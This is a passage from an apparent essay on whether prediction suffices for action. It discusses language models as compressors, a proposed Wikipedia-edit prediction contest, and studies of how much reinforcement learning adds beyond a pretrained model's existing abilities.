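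An agent that updates on its own actions can also worsen the problem of dogmatic beliefs. It may believe that any departure from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. It also notes that the agents' predictions of one another are consistent only if they all use the same oracle.

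### Language models as compressors

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares its agents to language models, which also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. Language models are strong general compressors, as Chinchilla 70B's results on photographs and speech show. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty language models and found a correlation of roughly −0.95 between the bits a model needed per character of text and its average score on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. So models that compress better tend to score higher on these tests, at least when they are trained in similar ways.

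*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, another essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that the Hutter Prize doesn't measure this kind of compression. The contest counts the size of the model, which prevents entrants from storing the answers in it but also excludes large models. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would have to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its extra size, and the contest's file is only one gigabyte. Under looser rules, the programmer Fabrice Bellard compressed the same file better than CMIX, a leading conventional compressor, using a transformer with 56 million parameters and a single graphics processor.

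The essay proposes a contest in predicting future edits to Wikipedia with a fixed amount of computation. The contest would not need to count model size, because entrants could not store text that nobody had written yet. Each entrant would see the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. This contest would measure modern predictors better. But it would still test passive prediction, since an entrant's forecasts would not change what the editors write, and a winner might be no better at choosing actions.

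### What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

Researchers can test how much a language model gains from reinforcement learning by comparing the model before and after. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported this comparison for its model R1-Zero. The company started with a model trained only to predict text, then rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. When the trained model answered each question 64 times and submitted the most common answer, it scored 86.7%.

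Such gains may come from new abilities or from using existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models a fixed number of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models usually caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

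If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in 128 is

$$1-0.98^{128}\approx 0.92$$

so a low success rate can hide an ability that the model already has. But someone has to recognise the correct answer among the 128. A model with many attempts and a reliable checker is really a predictor combined with a search. Even a random generator would eventually open the 64-bit lock by this standard. The result therefore shows that the original model often contains a good answer, and not that prediction alone would choose it.

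A simple calculation explains why training might mainly make existing answers more likely. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalising it for moving away from its original probabilities. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

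With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. This raises a correct answer's probability from 1% to 99.6%, but one that started at one in a trillion remains extremely unlikely. In practice, the model also has to produce an answer at least once before training can reward it, so reinforcement learning has an exploration problem here too.

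In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du obtained a similar improvement without any training. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions with a high overall probability under the original model. It aims to sample answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probabilities, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from about 50% to 75%, compared with 79% after reinforcement learning. The sampling method did slightly better than the trained model on programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered.

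This is some of the best evidence that a pretrained predictor already contains much of what reinforcement learning brings out. The method uses no reward and no checker, but it needs several times as much computation per answer. Unlike ordinary word-by-word sampling, it searches for answers that are probable as a whole. It also works only when probable answers tend to be good, since in text by people who mostly make the same mistake, the most probable answer would be that mistake.

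Other results suggest that longer training can add abilities. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many times it tried. Liu and colleagues also repeatedly reset the penalty to measure distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. By the formula above, three rounds of training, with a reset between rounds, could raise an answer's probability from one in a trillion to about 91% if the model found intermediate steps that earned some reward.

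The two findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues studied how existing training methods had changed particular models, so their finding doesn't rule out larger changes from longer or more varied training. ProRL's starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, so it hadn't been trained only to predict ordinary text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the best current ones.

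Comparisons of this kind can't settle whether perfect prediction would be enough to find the best action. A language model may act badly because it predicts imperfectly, or act well because its training data come from people who were pursuing goals. A textbook proof, for example, is the result of a search, although the text usually leaves out the failed attempts. A model that learns to continue such texts learns from planning that people have already done.

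A cleaner test would use data without goal-directed behaviour, such as the random driving on which Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model of a car-racing game. An agent that acted by perfectly predicting the next action in that data would only have reproduced random driving. The good driving came from the controller, which they selected for the reward it earned.
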